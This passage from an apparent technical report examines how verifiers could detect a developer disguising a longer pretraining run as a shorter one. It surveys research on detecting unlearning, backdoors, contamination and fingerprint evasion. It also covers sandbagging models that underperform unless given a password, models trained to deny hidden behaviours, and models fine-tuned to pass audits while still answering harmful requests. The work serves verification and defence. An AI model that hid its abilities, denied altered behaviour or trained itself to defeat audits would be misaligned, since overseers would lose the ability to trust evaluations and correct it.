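The traces also survive much further training. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens (p < 10⁻⁴). C's disguising fine-tune is 46 times shorter, so it would probably not erase the order of the real run. But C holds the real order, and the verifier can test only the declared one. If C declares the first 15 trillion tokens of the real run, the declared weights may still show a faint correlation with that order. An honest model should show a stronger correlation, because it finished training on that data recently. Someone would have to measure the normal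 strength on control models. C could also strengthen the correlation by training again on the last part of the declared data.

The test is more useful against a developer who hides that their model descends from a public model whose training data order is known. Rearranging the weights does not affect the result, as with the lineage test based on likelihoods. The test also works with part of the transcript, such as the relative order of Wikipedia articles, which a developer may be more willing to disclose than the full dataset.

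### Reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol because a developer can't hash answers the model hasn't produced yet. A developer can still log every answer, and a verifier can use the log to retrain a segment. But C could select or edit the answers to move the weights in a chosen direction, and the retrained segment would still match the record.

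The developer could commit to the prompts, the scoring code and the random seeds in advance. The verifier could then load a recorded checkpoint, regenerate some of the answers and compare them with the log. This would work best if the replay were exact, because a small rounding difference can change one token and then the rest of the answer.

A looser check is to calculate how likely the recorded checkpoint was to produce each logged answer. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) proposes this as a defence for groups of computers that train a model together by reinforcement learning, where a dishonest participant may submit poisoned answers. It suits groups whose members all run the same model, and a verifier with the recorded checkpoint can make the same calculation. Text that C wrote to steer the weights might stand out as very improbable. If C instead generated many answers and kept only the useful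 ones, each would look plausible on its own.

Nobody appears to have tested either check on a developer who disguises earlier training. Liu and Sharma's system covers the training updates but not other parts of the workflow. Until better checks exist, a verifier could compare the size of the declared reinforcement learning step with the sizes of such steps in honest models. Qi and colleagues found that these steps were usually small, so a large one would be a reason to examine the logged answers more closely.

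## Training detectors on models known to have been altered

The weight measurements and transcript checks described so far require someone to decide in advance what a disguise would look like. A verifier could instead collect models known to be altered and models known to be honestly declared, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier can use any pattern that separates the two groups, including patterns nobody thought to look for. There are no disguised models to train on, so the evidence about this approach comes from fine-tunes that remove or hide something else.

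### Detecting unlearning

Unlearning is the closest parallel that researchers have tested. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, made four chat models unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The models were Zephyr 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Yi 34B. Each went through two methods separately:

- RMU trains a few middle layers so that text on the unwanted subject always produces roughly the same random vector inside the model.
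- NPO treats answers on the subject as bad examples and pushes their probability below what the original model gave them.

For each model and unlearning method, the researchers put the same questions to the original and the unlearned version, then trained a small classifier to identify which version a response came from. One type of classifier used the text of the response, and the other used activations from the model's final layer, the numbers it uses to calculate the next token's probabilities. Half the training questions came from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and half from MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. The test used new questions from both, plus everyday chat prompts from the UltraChat dataset.

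Classifiers using only the text of model output detected NPO with an accuracy of about 99% or more for all four models, even on prompts unrelated to the unlearned subject. But NPO lowered MMLU scores by 5 to 31 points, and some models answered ordinary exam questions with strings of meaningless placeholder tokens. No developer trying to disguise a model would submit one this damaged. RMU lowered scores by only 1 to 4 points, so it is a better guide to what a careful developer could do. The table gives the accuracy of the RMU classifiers; guessing would score 50%.

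| Model | Text, hazardous topics | Text, general exam | Text, everyday chat | Activations, lowest of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 98.3% |
| Yi 34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 99.9% |

Chen and colleagues' main claim is over 90% accuracy even on unrelated prompts. Classifiers trained on activations reach that level for every model. After RMU, classifiers trained on text reach it only for Yi on the exam questions, and the one for Zephyr was barely better than guessing.

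Detection from text worked much better for the largest model than for the smallest, but on unrelated prompts it worked slightly better for Llama than for Qwen, which is larger. The four models also come from different families and needed different RMU settings, so size may not be the cause. C's 10-billion-parameter model is between Llama and Qwen in size, and detection from text scored below 80% for both on the general exam.

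The activations carry more information because RMU changes the model's internal processing even when its answers look normal. Chen and colleagues found that activations in the layers RMU had edited shifted along one of their main directions, even on unrelated questions. By the final layer, no single direction showed the shift clearly, but a small neural network could still tell the two versions apart. To use this signal, a verifier needs the weights or an enclave that runs the model and records its activations.

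### Judging a model instead of a response

These figures are for individual responses, but a verifier judges a whole model and can ask it as many questions as it likes. With the 67.6% accuracy for Llama on everyday chat, a majority vote over 101 responses would be right more than 99.9% of the time if the classifier were equally accurate on both versions and its errors were independent. Under these assumptions, even a weak text classifier could be enough to judge a model.

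However, repeated questions only average out errors that vary from one response to the next. Each classifier was trained on one original model and one unlearned model, so it could use any difference between the two. Chen and colleagues didn't include ordinary fine-tunes as controls. Extra instruction tuning might also have moved Zephyr's activations away from the original's, and the classifier might then have labelled the tuned model as unlearned. In that case, more questions would only have made the classifier more confident in the wrong label. This matters for telling Developer A from Developer C, since both fine-tuned their models on 50 billion tokens.

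### Transfer to unfamiliar models and methods

The verifier can't train a detector on honest and disguised versions of C's model, because only C could make them. The detector would therefore have to work on a model it wasn't trained on, and probably on an unfamiliar disguise.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the RMU activation classifiers transfer between models. The classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen and Yi scored 94 to 99% on one another's models but only 75 to 82% on Llama. The one trained on Llama scored 49 to 58% on the other three, close to guessing. The low scores may have arisen partly because the models' activations have different dimensions, so the researchers had to compress or pad them to fit. But a verifier with only the Llama classifier could not have told from its 99.6% accuracy on Llama that it would fail on the other models.

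Transfer between prompt sets was worse. Text classifiers trained only on responses about the hazardous topics scored at least 91% on new questions about those topics, but only 52 to 61% on the general exam. Mixing both kinds of prompt into the training data solved much of the problem for the three larger models. For C's disguise, though, the verifier wouldn't know which prompts to include, because the amount of pretraining isn't tied to a particular topic.

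There is no direct result on whether a classifier trained to detect one unlearning method can detect another. Chen and colleagues trained separate classifiers for RMU and NPO and didn't try either on the other method. They used statistics from one NPO model to identify which prompts concerned the unlearned subject in both NPO and RMU models, with an accuracy above 70%. That test starts from a model already known to be unlearned, so it doesn't help a verifier decide whether a model was altered.

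From 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran TrojAI, a programme in which teams built detectors for models with backdoors, or hidden triggers, and submitted the detectors for testing on unseen models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports how detectors from three rounds of image classification performed on models from the other rounds. One team's third-round detectors worked well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors transferred more widely with each round, probably because the team had more kinds of altered models to learn from. Its fourth-round detectors also did well on second-round models and moderately well on third-round ones.

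This success involved image classifiers with planted backdoors, and the teams had to do a lot of extra work to adapt a technique from images to language. Detectors that examined only the weights did best on small models with a reference set. They were much less effective on large, complex models because the backdoor changed the weight statistics too little to stand out.

The training technique also affects how well a human or automated auditor does. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as favouring a particular country, and trained them to deny it when asked. An automated investigator found the behaviour more easily in models trained on artificial documents about it than in models trained on demonstrations of it. Stronger training against confession made the audits harder still. A detection rate measured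 on one technique is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, and C can choose which technique to use.

### When the other side knows the tests

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested a situation closer to C's than the unlearning research, where the researchers weren't trying to evade a detector. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team fine-tuned five copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that didn't affect their scores.

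A second team had 160 hours of work to find the sandbaggers, using transcripts, prompts and internal activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. The practice round and the final game included ten models in total, too few to estimate a detection rate, but false accusations were clearly as much of a problem as missed sandbaggers.

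The sandbaggers were hardest to detect when the first team trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers. C could likewise train its model to imitate one from an honest 15-trillion-token run, perhaps adding a password that restores full performance. The most useful countermeasure was fine-tuning the suspect model on one correct answer from the test, which restored full performance in every sandbagger. Fine-tuning this way sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so an improvement alone wouldn't prove that C was hiding anything.

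C could also use later training to hide what it had done. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on benchmark questions and worked answers, which is a way to cheat on leaderboards. They tested ten methods for recognising which questions the models had trained on. With the Qwen2.5 7B model, the best method averaged 0.89 across six benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A short round of reinforcement learning on other questions lowered the scores of most methods, and longer training lowered them further.

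The contaminated model kept its advantage after reinforcement learning, averaging 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had never trained on their questions. Wang and colleagues traced the weakening of the signs of contamination to a part of the training objective that limits how far each update can move the model's probabilities. Many reinforcement learning methods share this feature, so ordinary post-training could weaken the traces of an earlier alteration even if the developer didn't intend it to.

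When the researchers instead contaminated an advanced reasoning model in its last training step, almost all the methods were close to guessing from the start. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had never trained on, so its confidence no longer distinguished those from the questions it had trained on. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) describes existing methods as ineffective for contamination during reinforcement learning itself and proposes a separate detector for it.

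### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A detector may do better if it can compare the declared model with a trusted reference. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 passages of unrelated web text through models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens and translated it into words. They also added the difference back into the model to exaggerate its effect. This made a model trained on false facts about baking use recipe language in answers to unrelated prompts.

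An AI agent with these results, plus five chances to question both versions, identified the general purpose of the fine-tune in 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only question the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 chances. But the agents failed when the researchers mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. Broad chat tuning also left little or no readable trace. C's 50 billion tokens would resemble these harder cases, particularly if C mixed real instruction data into them.

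Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave their agent the fine-tuning dataset and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent audited eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones 20 times each. With all its tools, it detected 56.2% of the harmful fine-tunes at a false alarm rate of 1%. When it could only question the two models, it detected 1.4%, hardly more than the false alarm rate. The dataset was one of its most useful sources of evidence, and C would supply that dataset.

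Even the 56.2% detection rate depends on allowing one false alarm. The harmless models account for 100 audits, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. If the threshold allows none, the detection rate falls to 6.2%. Those 100 audits also cover only five models, too few to show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about an honest developer it had never audited before.

### The missing experiment

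A test of disguised training needs honest and disguised models that are otherwise as similar as possible, because a classifier will use any difference it finds. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses earlier tests for whether a model had trained on certain texts. In some of them, a classifier could separate "seen" from "unseen" texts without using the model at all, because the two groups came from different dates. Braun also simulated a simple test on activations in which there was nothing to detect, and its false alarm rate ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on the size of the control set. A corrected version failed to detect contamination in real models that researchers had contaminated on purpose.

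For C's case, researchers could start with models of 100 million parameters, trained on either 150 billion or 600 billion tokens. This gives the same number of tokens per parameter as C's declared and real runs. A fine-tune of 500 million tokens then takes up the same share of the long run as C's disguise. Each model would belong to one of four groups:

| Pretraining | Fine-tune | What the group represents |
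| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Ordinary | Developer A |
| Long | Ordinary | A false declaration without a disguise |
| Long | Disguising | Developer C |
| Short | Disguising | A control for the disguise method itself |

If a detector can't separate the first two groups, pretraining length leaves no trace that it can use, and C has nothing to disguise from it. If it flags the last group as often as C's, it is detecting the fine-tuning method rather than the hidden pretraining. Ordinary and disguising fine-tunes should use the same number of tokens and move the weights by about the same distance. The short runs should be complete runs rather than early checkpoints from long ones, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and a detector could recognise an early checkpoint by the missing final phase.

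The researchers should try several disguises, for example:

- a penalty that pulls the singular values towards those of short runs;
- blending the weights with an early checkpoint and repairing the damage with further training;
- training the model to imitate the outputs of a short-run model;
- any of these followed by reinforcement learning on simple tasks.

Only disguised models that keep most of the benefit of the longer run, say 90%, should count. Otherwise the detector could score well on broken models, as it could with NPO.

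The researchers could hold out one family and one disguise at a time for testing, because a random split would put models from the same family and with the same disguise in both training and testing. With six families and the four disguises above, this gives 24 tests. In each test, the researchers would set the threshold to flag 1% of honest models from the other five families, then report detections and false alarms in the held-out family. They should publish the lowest detection rate as well as the average, because C would choose the disguise that works best.

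With 50 short and ten long runs per family, the experiment would include 300 honest models, so a 1% false alarm rate would mean three false alarms. Each test would have only ten disguised models, enough to distinguish a 90% detection rate from 30% but not from 80%. The training would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 5% of C's declared run. That would take 64 H100s about nine days at peak speed, and perhaps three or four weeks in practice.

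In a second round, the people making the disguises could train against the detector, as C would. The researchers should also repeat a few runs with larger models, because existing evidence conflicts on how model size affects detection. Working from text, Chen and colleagues detected unlearning most easily in their largest model, while Reese and colleagues report that detectors based on weights got worse as models grew. At one billion parameters and the same number of tokens per parameter, a single long run would cost about three quarters as much as the whole small experiment.

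## Looking for signals that contradict each other

A verifier can measure several signatures in honest models and learn which values occur together, even without examples of disguised models. If C's fine-tune moves one signature further than another, the declared model may combine values that never occur together in an honest model.

The argument has three premises:

1. Several signatures depend on the length of training, and they still change between 15 and 60 trillion tokens.
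2. In honest models, these signatures keep a stable relation to one another.
3. One light fine-tune can't set them all to the values of the declared run.

If all three are true, the disguise shows up as a contradiction between signatures. For example, one might fit a training run of 15 trillion tokens while another fits 30 trillion.

### An invented example

Suppose two signatures each give an estimate of the number of training tokens. On a log₁₀ scale, C's real token count is log₁₀(60/15) = 0.60 above the declared count. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, which is a factor of about 1.4 in tokens. Across the control models, the errors of the two estimates correlate at 0.8, so when one estimate is too high for a model, the other usually is too.

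C's disguise corrects the first signature fully and the second only halfway, which leaves the second 0.30 too high. Taken alone, the second reading is 0.30 / 0.15 = 2 standard errors off. If errors follow a normal distribution, about one honest model in 22 would be that far off by chance. But errors that rise and fall together mostly cancel when the verifier subtracts one reading from the other. The standard error of the difference is

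0.15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.095,

so the gap between the readings is 0.30 / 0.095 = 3.2 standard errors. Fewer than one honest model in 600 would show a gap that large.

| What the disguise corrects | Tokens suggested by the two signatures | Standard errors from the declared value | Gap in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60 trillion and 60 trillion | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| One fully, one halfway | 15 trillion and 30 trillion | 0 and 2 | 3.2 |
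| Both halfway | 30 trillion and 30 trillion | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| Both fully | 15 trillion and 15 trillion | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The gap reveals a disguise only if it is uneven. If C corrects both signatures fully, nothing remains to find, and if it corrects both partly but equally, there is still no gap. A verifier would therefore compare each reading with the declaration as well as with the other reading.

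The result also depends heavily on the correlation. With independent errors, the same gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, which is weaker evidence than the second reading alone. The comparison helps only when the correlation exceeds 0.5. If the verifier measured a correlation of 0.8 on 30 control models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.90, which would put the gap between 2.3 and 4.5 standard errors.

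### Do signatures depend on training length?

In the lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, Finlayson (2026) called it "an open question" whether one can infer from an open-weight model how its developer trained it. There are at least three candidate signatures, and the evidence for each is mixed.

**Loss on pretraining-like text.** A longer training run should lower this loss, but at C's scale the expected difference is small. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives a fitted formula in which the part of the loss that depends on the number of tokens D is 410.7 / D^0.28. This part is 0.084 for 15 trillion tokens and 0.057 for 60 trillion, a difference of 0.027. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the runs used to fit the formula.

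Other influences on the loss are much larger. In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemma-2 model 96 steps of ordinary fine-tuning as a control in a fingerprinting experiment. Its perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text fell from 27.7 to just under 20, a drop in loss of about 0.33, or 12 times the expected effect of C's extra 45 trillion tokens. C would need to raise the loss rather than lower it, but the result shows that brief training can easily outweigh the effect of the extra tokens. A developer with better data would also reach a lower loss without any extra tokens.

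**Damage from quantization.** Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The damage is usually measured as the relative increase in loss, so a rise from 2.00 to 2.06 is 3% damage. Two research groups reported in 2024 that quantization does more damage to models trained on more data, which would make the damage a useful signature of how much data a model was trained on.

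Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that both groups mistook the effect of the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for an effect of the data. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage rose early, then stayed roughly level for about ten trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. It rose sharply when the developers began to lower the rate. The researchers then trained models with 160 million parameters on different amounts of data, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. All of them showed similar damage after the learning rate had come down.

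Training length may still have an effect. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run, quantization damage did increase with the number of tokens, but changing the peak learning rate had a larger effect. A verifier who knew C's true schedule might learn something from the damage, but would have to get the schedule from C.

*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) gives a more recent explanation of why trained models tolerate quantization, but it doesn't restore the link. It compares pretrained models with randomly initialized ones. Rounding distorts the weights of both about equally, but the error grows much less as it passes through the pretrained model, because each block tends to counteract the error it receives. So training creates this tolerance, but C's case needs a comparison between long and very long training.

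**Spectral statistics of the weight matrices** summarise each matrix's singular values. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) describes several, including the stable rank and a power-law exponent, α, which measures how quickly the largest values thin out. A common rule of thumb treats an α between 2 and 4 as healthy and one above 4 as a sign of too little training. Batch size, the amount of data used for each update, also affects these statistics. Preen and Smith tested whether the statistics predict privacy leaks in small image and tabular networks, which is a very different task from estimating how many tokens a language model was trained on.

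In language models, the shape of the spectrum seems to settle early in training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, divided each matrix's singular values by their sum to compare only their relative sizes, and tracked the result through the training of four models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the change per step peaked at about 0.01 and fell to about 0.0001 after the first 1,000 steps. The weights kept changing long afterwards, and the loss kept falling slowly. Tiny changes in the spectrum could still add up over millions of updates, so its shape might differ between a model trained on 15 trillion tokens and one trained on 60 trillion. These runs were too short to show such a difference.

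*Diffract* found that in models with 1 billion parameters, the spectra of the attention matrices were fairly smooth after 20 billion tokens and had developed outliers and several narrow peaks by 100 billion. Larger models trained on 5 or 6 trillion tokens had such peaks too. Over the same range, the matrices around the hidden units fitted a power law less and less well. A verifier could probably use these features to tell a very short run from a normal one, but C's declared and real runs both go far past the point where the peaks appear.

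*The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) uses a related measure based on the model's outputs, an exponent fitted to how the model's scores for possible next tokens fall from highest to lowest. In two Pythia models, this exponent was 1.48 to 1.50 at step 8,000, about 6% of the way through training, and trained models ended between 1.57 and 1.62. If it kept rising at that rate on a log scale, quadrupling the tokens would add roughly 0.05, which is as large as the spread among the final values, so a verifier could hardly estimate C's training length from the exponent.

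### Do honest models agree with each other?

The second premise requires signatures whose errors are positively correlated, as in the invented example. Loss and quantization damage may be such a pair. When a developer sharply lowers the learning rate at the end of a run, loss falls and quantization damage rises. Both changes look like the effect of longer training, so both estimates would err in the same direction. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this correlation across independently trained models.

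Post-training could break the relation between loss and quantization damage. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tracked this damage in SmolLM3 through each later stage of training. Training on longer documents reduced it, and a further stage on reasoning data increased it sharply. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training then reduced it again. The released model is a weighted average, 90% from the preference-trained checkpoint and 10% from an earlier one, and it showed less damage than either. Averaging checkpoints is a common way to improve a model, so an honest developer could release a model with a low loss, which would suggest long training, and unusually low quantization damage, which would suggest short training.

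The choice of optimizer may have a similar effect on the spectrum. Muon, a recent alternative to the usual AdamW, evens out the singular values of each update. Finlayson suggests that weights trained with Muon might have singular values with unusually low variance, but he says that inferring the optimizer from the weights has not yet been researched. If he is right about the variance, a verifier whose control models all used AdamW might see a contradiction in every honestly declared model trained with Muon.

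Control models would therefore have to match the declared recipe, including the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, any averaging and all post-training. But C would supply that recipe, and could choose one that explains an odd combination of readings. For example, C could claim to have averaged two checkpoints, which would be hard to dismiss without having the checkpoints.

### What can a light fine-tune change?

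C's fine-tune uses 50 billion tokens, and some signatures change easily with less training than that. The Gemma-2 experiment changed the loss within 96 steps. Some stages of SmolLM3's post-training increased its quantization damage and others reduced it, although some of those stages were much longer than C's fine-tune.

The spectrum is harder to change. Ordinary post-training barely changes the singular values, and *Diffract* found the same for continued pretraining. The researchers further trained models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on mathematics, instructions, code or ordinary text, mostly for 10 to 20 billion tokens. The models improved at the new subject, and restoring a retrained model's old singular values did not affect its quality. If short and long runs left different spectra, a fine-tune that corrected only C's loss and quantization damage would probably leave the long run's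 spectrum in place, and the verifier could find a contradiction.

However, a signature that barely changes over 50 billion tokens of fine-tuning may also barely change over the last 45 trillion tokens of pretraining, as the early settling of the spectrum suggests. A useful signature has to change noticeably over those 45 trillion tokens and hardly at all over the 50 billion that follow. Such a signature could exist, since the pretraining stretch is 900 times longer than the fine-tuning, but none of the three candidates has met both conditions in an experiment.

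These results also come from fine-tunes that weren't designed to change a signature. They show what ordinary training leaves unchanged, but C would choose its training to change it.

### An audit with two signals

The audit for removed refusals in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, published in July 2026, already combines a signal from the weights with one from the model's internal activity. It compares the suspect model with a trusted reference in two ways:

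- The activation signal measures how differently the model responds internally to harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the same quantity for the reference. It is near 1 if refusals are intact and falls towards 0 if someone has removed them.
- The weight signal is 1 divided by the stable rank of the weight difference, averaged over the matrices, so it is near 1 when each change consists mostly of one piece.

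The audit puts both signals on a common scale and adds them. The test set had 57 altered models and 37 harmless ones, mostly instruction fine-tunes and merges of several models. In the last column, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Signal | Altered models caught | Harmless models flagged | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations only | 63% | 14% | 0.84 |
| Weights only | 90% | 22% | 0.90 |
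| Both | 93% | 14% | 0.95 |

The combined audit wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 harmless models: 3 of the 26 instruction fine-tunes and 2 of the 9 merges. When the researchers set the threshold using all but one model family and tested on the one left out, the audit caught 90% of altered models and flagged 11% of harmless ones. Because the test included only 37 harmless models, the actual false alarm rate could be about twice the measured rate.

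Adding two signals differs from looking for a contradiction between them, because the sum is highest when both point to an alteration. Adding them helps here because each catches cases that the other misses, but a disagreement between them was harder to interpret. In one check, the researchers edited a model's weights in a direction unrelated to its main refusal mechanism. The weight signal reached its maximum, while the activation signal stayed at 0.99. This contradiction correctly indicated that someone had edited the weights, but the model still refused harmful requests. In another check, the researchers trained refusals back into an altered model, and the weight signal was again at its maximum. A contradiction in C's model would likewise be evidence of an unusual change, but Developer A might have made that change for an ordinary reason.

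Both signals also depend on the same reference model, so the wrong reference can make both fail. When the auditor mistakenly used the raw pretrained model instead of the correct chat version, the weight signal fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still enough to detect the alteration. But when the reference was an altered model, both signals looked normal in both of the models tested, so they did not contradict each other. The three candidate signatures of training length avoid this dependence because a verifier can measure them on the declared weights alone.

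The audit also failed against a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained to defeat it. The model passed on both signals while still answering harmful requests, and its other abilities got slightly worse. Six ordinary fine-tunes that weakened refusals had left the weight signal high, so this kind of failure seems to require deliberate effort, which a verifier has to expect from C.

### Billions of weights and only a few tests

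The failure under targeted training points to a general objection. Three signatures impose three conditions on a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers, so there must be a vast number of settings that satisfy all three, and C only has to find one. Adding ten more signatures would hardly reduce the number of settings that work.

C has a great deal of freedom because it can adjust so many weights, but the settings it chooses also have to keep the model useful. This matters most for the loss, because a low loss on ordinary text is a large part of what C gained from the longer run. C would give up much of that gain if it raised the loss on all such text to the level of a 15-trillion-token run. It could instead try to raise the loss only on text it doesn't care about, such as forum posts, and stay strong in mathematics and code. A verifier could then measure the loss separately for many kinds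 of text and check whether honest models ever show such a profile. An honest developer's model might well show one if it was trained heavily on mathematics and code, so this check would need control models with a similar data mix.

The other two signatures offer less protection. Nobody has shown that a capable model needs a particular level of quantization damage or a particular spectrum, so C might be able to change either without losing much capability. Changing them could have side effects on properties that C didn't think to control, and a verifier could look for those side effects with signatures developed later. This is a reasonable hope, but no measurements support it yet.

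A more practical defence is for the verifier to publish its method but keep the test inputs private, so that C can't check whether its disguise works on them. Two recent experiments on lineage fingerprints support this idea.

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) feed 200 prompts to a model and record how far each layer moves the model's internal vector, relative to the vector's length. They combine this with two similar measures into a profile, then compare the profiles of two models. All 98 related pairs of models scored above the threshold of 0.5, and all 672 unrelated pairs scored below it. The researchers then trained two models to hide where they came from. The similarity score dropped almost to −1, the lowest possible, on the prompts used in that training, but stayed above 0.5 on 200 private prompts from a different dataset. Stronger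 training of this kind reduced the score on the private prompts only a little further and made the models much worse.

The Gemma-2 experiment in *ATTNDIFF* gave a similar result with a fingerprint based on how the model attends to earlier tokens. The attacker knew between 12 and 48 of the 60 pairs of test prompts. With 12 known pairs, similarity fell from 0.992 to 0.738 on those pairs but was still 0.991 on a fresh set of 60. With 48 known pairs, similarity on the fresh set was still 0.988. The researchers caution that they tested one pair of models with a small training budget, and that the attack didn't directly minimize the similarity score.

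Secret inputs would probably protect a test of training length less well. In both experiments, the attacker worked from at most 200 prompts, and the change stayed largely confined to them. C has 50 billion tokens to work with, can draw on the same kinds of public text as the verifier, and wants to change a general property of the model. If C raises the loss on a large and varied sample of web pages, the loss will presumably rise on the verifier's secret web pages too.

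Secrecy hardly helps with the spectrum. The spectrum depends only on the weights, not on any test input, so C can compute every singular value before submitting the model. The verifier could hide which statistics it uses, but C could try to match the whole spectrum. Quantization damage falls in between. The verifier could choose the precision, method and test text in secret, but Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found similar trends across three common quantization methods, so a disguise that works for one may work for the others.

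The verifier also can't use the fingerprints themselves to estimate training length. In C's case, the verifier wants to measure further training, but a good lineage fingerprint barely changes with it. Tang and colleagues still measured a similarity of 0.9995 between Llama 2 and Llemma, its heavily retrained descendant.

### How hiding JPEG compression worked out

Image forensics has been through a similar contest. Software that saves a picture as a JPEG divides it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 coefficients, which describe patterns from coarse to fine. It then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of some step. With a step of 10, for example, 13 becomes 10. If someone later saves the picture in an uncompressed format, its coefficients still cluster around those multiples. An analyst who finds the clusters knows that the picture was once a JPEG, even if its owner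 says otherwise.

*Anti-Forensics of Digital Image Compression* (Stamm and Liu, 2011) showed how to hide the signs of compression by adding noise to the coefficients. The noise filled in the gaps, so a test for gaps found nothing, and the overall distribution looked like that of a picture that had never been compressed.

But the added noise left its own traces. Lai and Böhme (2011), in *Countering Counter-Forensics*, cropped a few pixels from the edge of a suspect picture, which shifts the grid of blocks, and compared the fine-detail coefficients before and after. In an untouched picture the two sets vary about equally, but the added noise followed the old grid, so the two sets varied by different amounts. Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2013), in *Revealing the Traces of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics*, compressed suspect pictures again at a range of settings and found that the added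 noise disappeared when the setting matched the original. In both cases, the disguise corrected one statistic but disturbed another. A verifier would hope to find the same kind of contradiction in C's model.

*JPEG Anti-Forensics with Improved Tradeoff Between Forensic Undetectability and Image Quality* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2014) describes a disguise designed to evade the new detectors. The disguise smooths the block edges as well as the coefficients, adjusts the statistic that the cropping test relies on, and does less visible damage to the picture than the earlier method.

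The image analysts had two advantages that a verifier lacks. JPEG rounding follows a published standard, so they could calculate exactly what an honest file should look like, whereas no formula gives the singular values of an honest 15-trillion-token run. They could also make thousands of disguised pictures in an afternoon and study the flaws in each. But a developer under an agreement can't revise a model after submitting it. If the verifier keeps the file, or a committed copy stays available for testing, C's disguise also has to survive detectors that researchers invent years later.

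## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Signatures, trained classifiers and combined audits all produce a score, and the verifier has to decide how high a score justifies accusing a developer. That depends on how often honestly declared models score as high, which the verifier has to estimate using control models.

### From a score to a p-value

Suppose a higher score means that a model looks more like a disguised one. The verifier runs the test on n control models and on the declared model, then calculates

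p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses this formula. If the declared model is honest and comparable to the controls, it is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 19 controls, it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05, however extreme the score. Reaching 0.01 takes 99 controls. The same logic applies to the shuffled copies in Zhu and colleagues' independence test, but a computer can make a million of those from one file, whereas every control model needs its own training run.

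Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of controls the verifier might have had. If the verifier flags any model that scores above all 19 controls, the average false alarm rate is 5%, but the rate for a particular set may be much higher. It exceeds 10% whenever none of the 19 controls comes from the highest-scoring tenth of honest models, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%.

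Similar arithmetic gives the number of controls a strict standard requires. Suppose an agreement demands 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the probability that n independent honest controls would all pass is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So the verifier needs 299 controls if all of them pass, or 473 if one fails.

### Which controls count

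Fine-tunes of one base model don't count as separate controls. *Training Leaves Traces* counts the 84 pairs of unrelated models in one of its benchmarks as three controls, because they involve only three independently trained reference models. With three controls, the p-value can't fall below 0.25. With the seven independent models that the paper compared with Llama 2, the minimum is 0.125.

The problem is worse for a signature of training length. Twenty instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B all come from one pretraining run, and if that run left an unusual spectrum, all twenty probably have it. When N models come in families of m and scores within a family correlate at r, they are worth about

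N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent models for estimating the average score. Ten families of 20 models with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore worth about 11 models, not 200.

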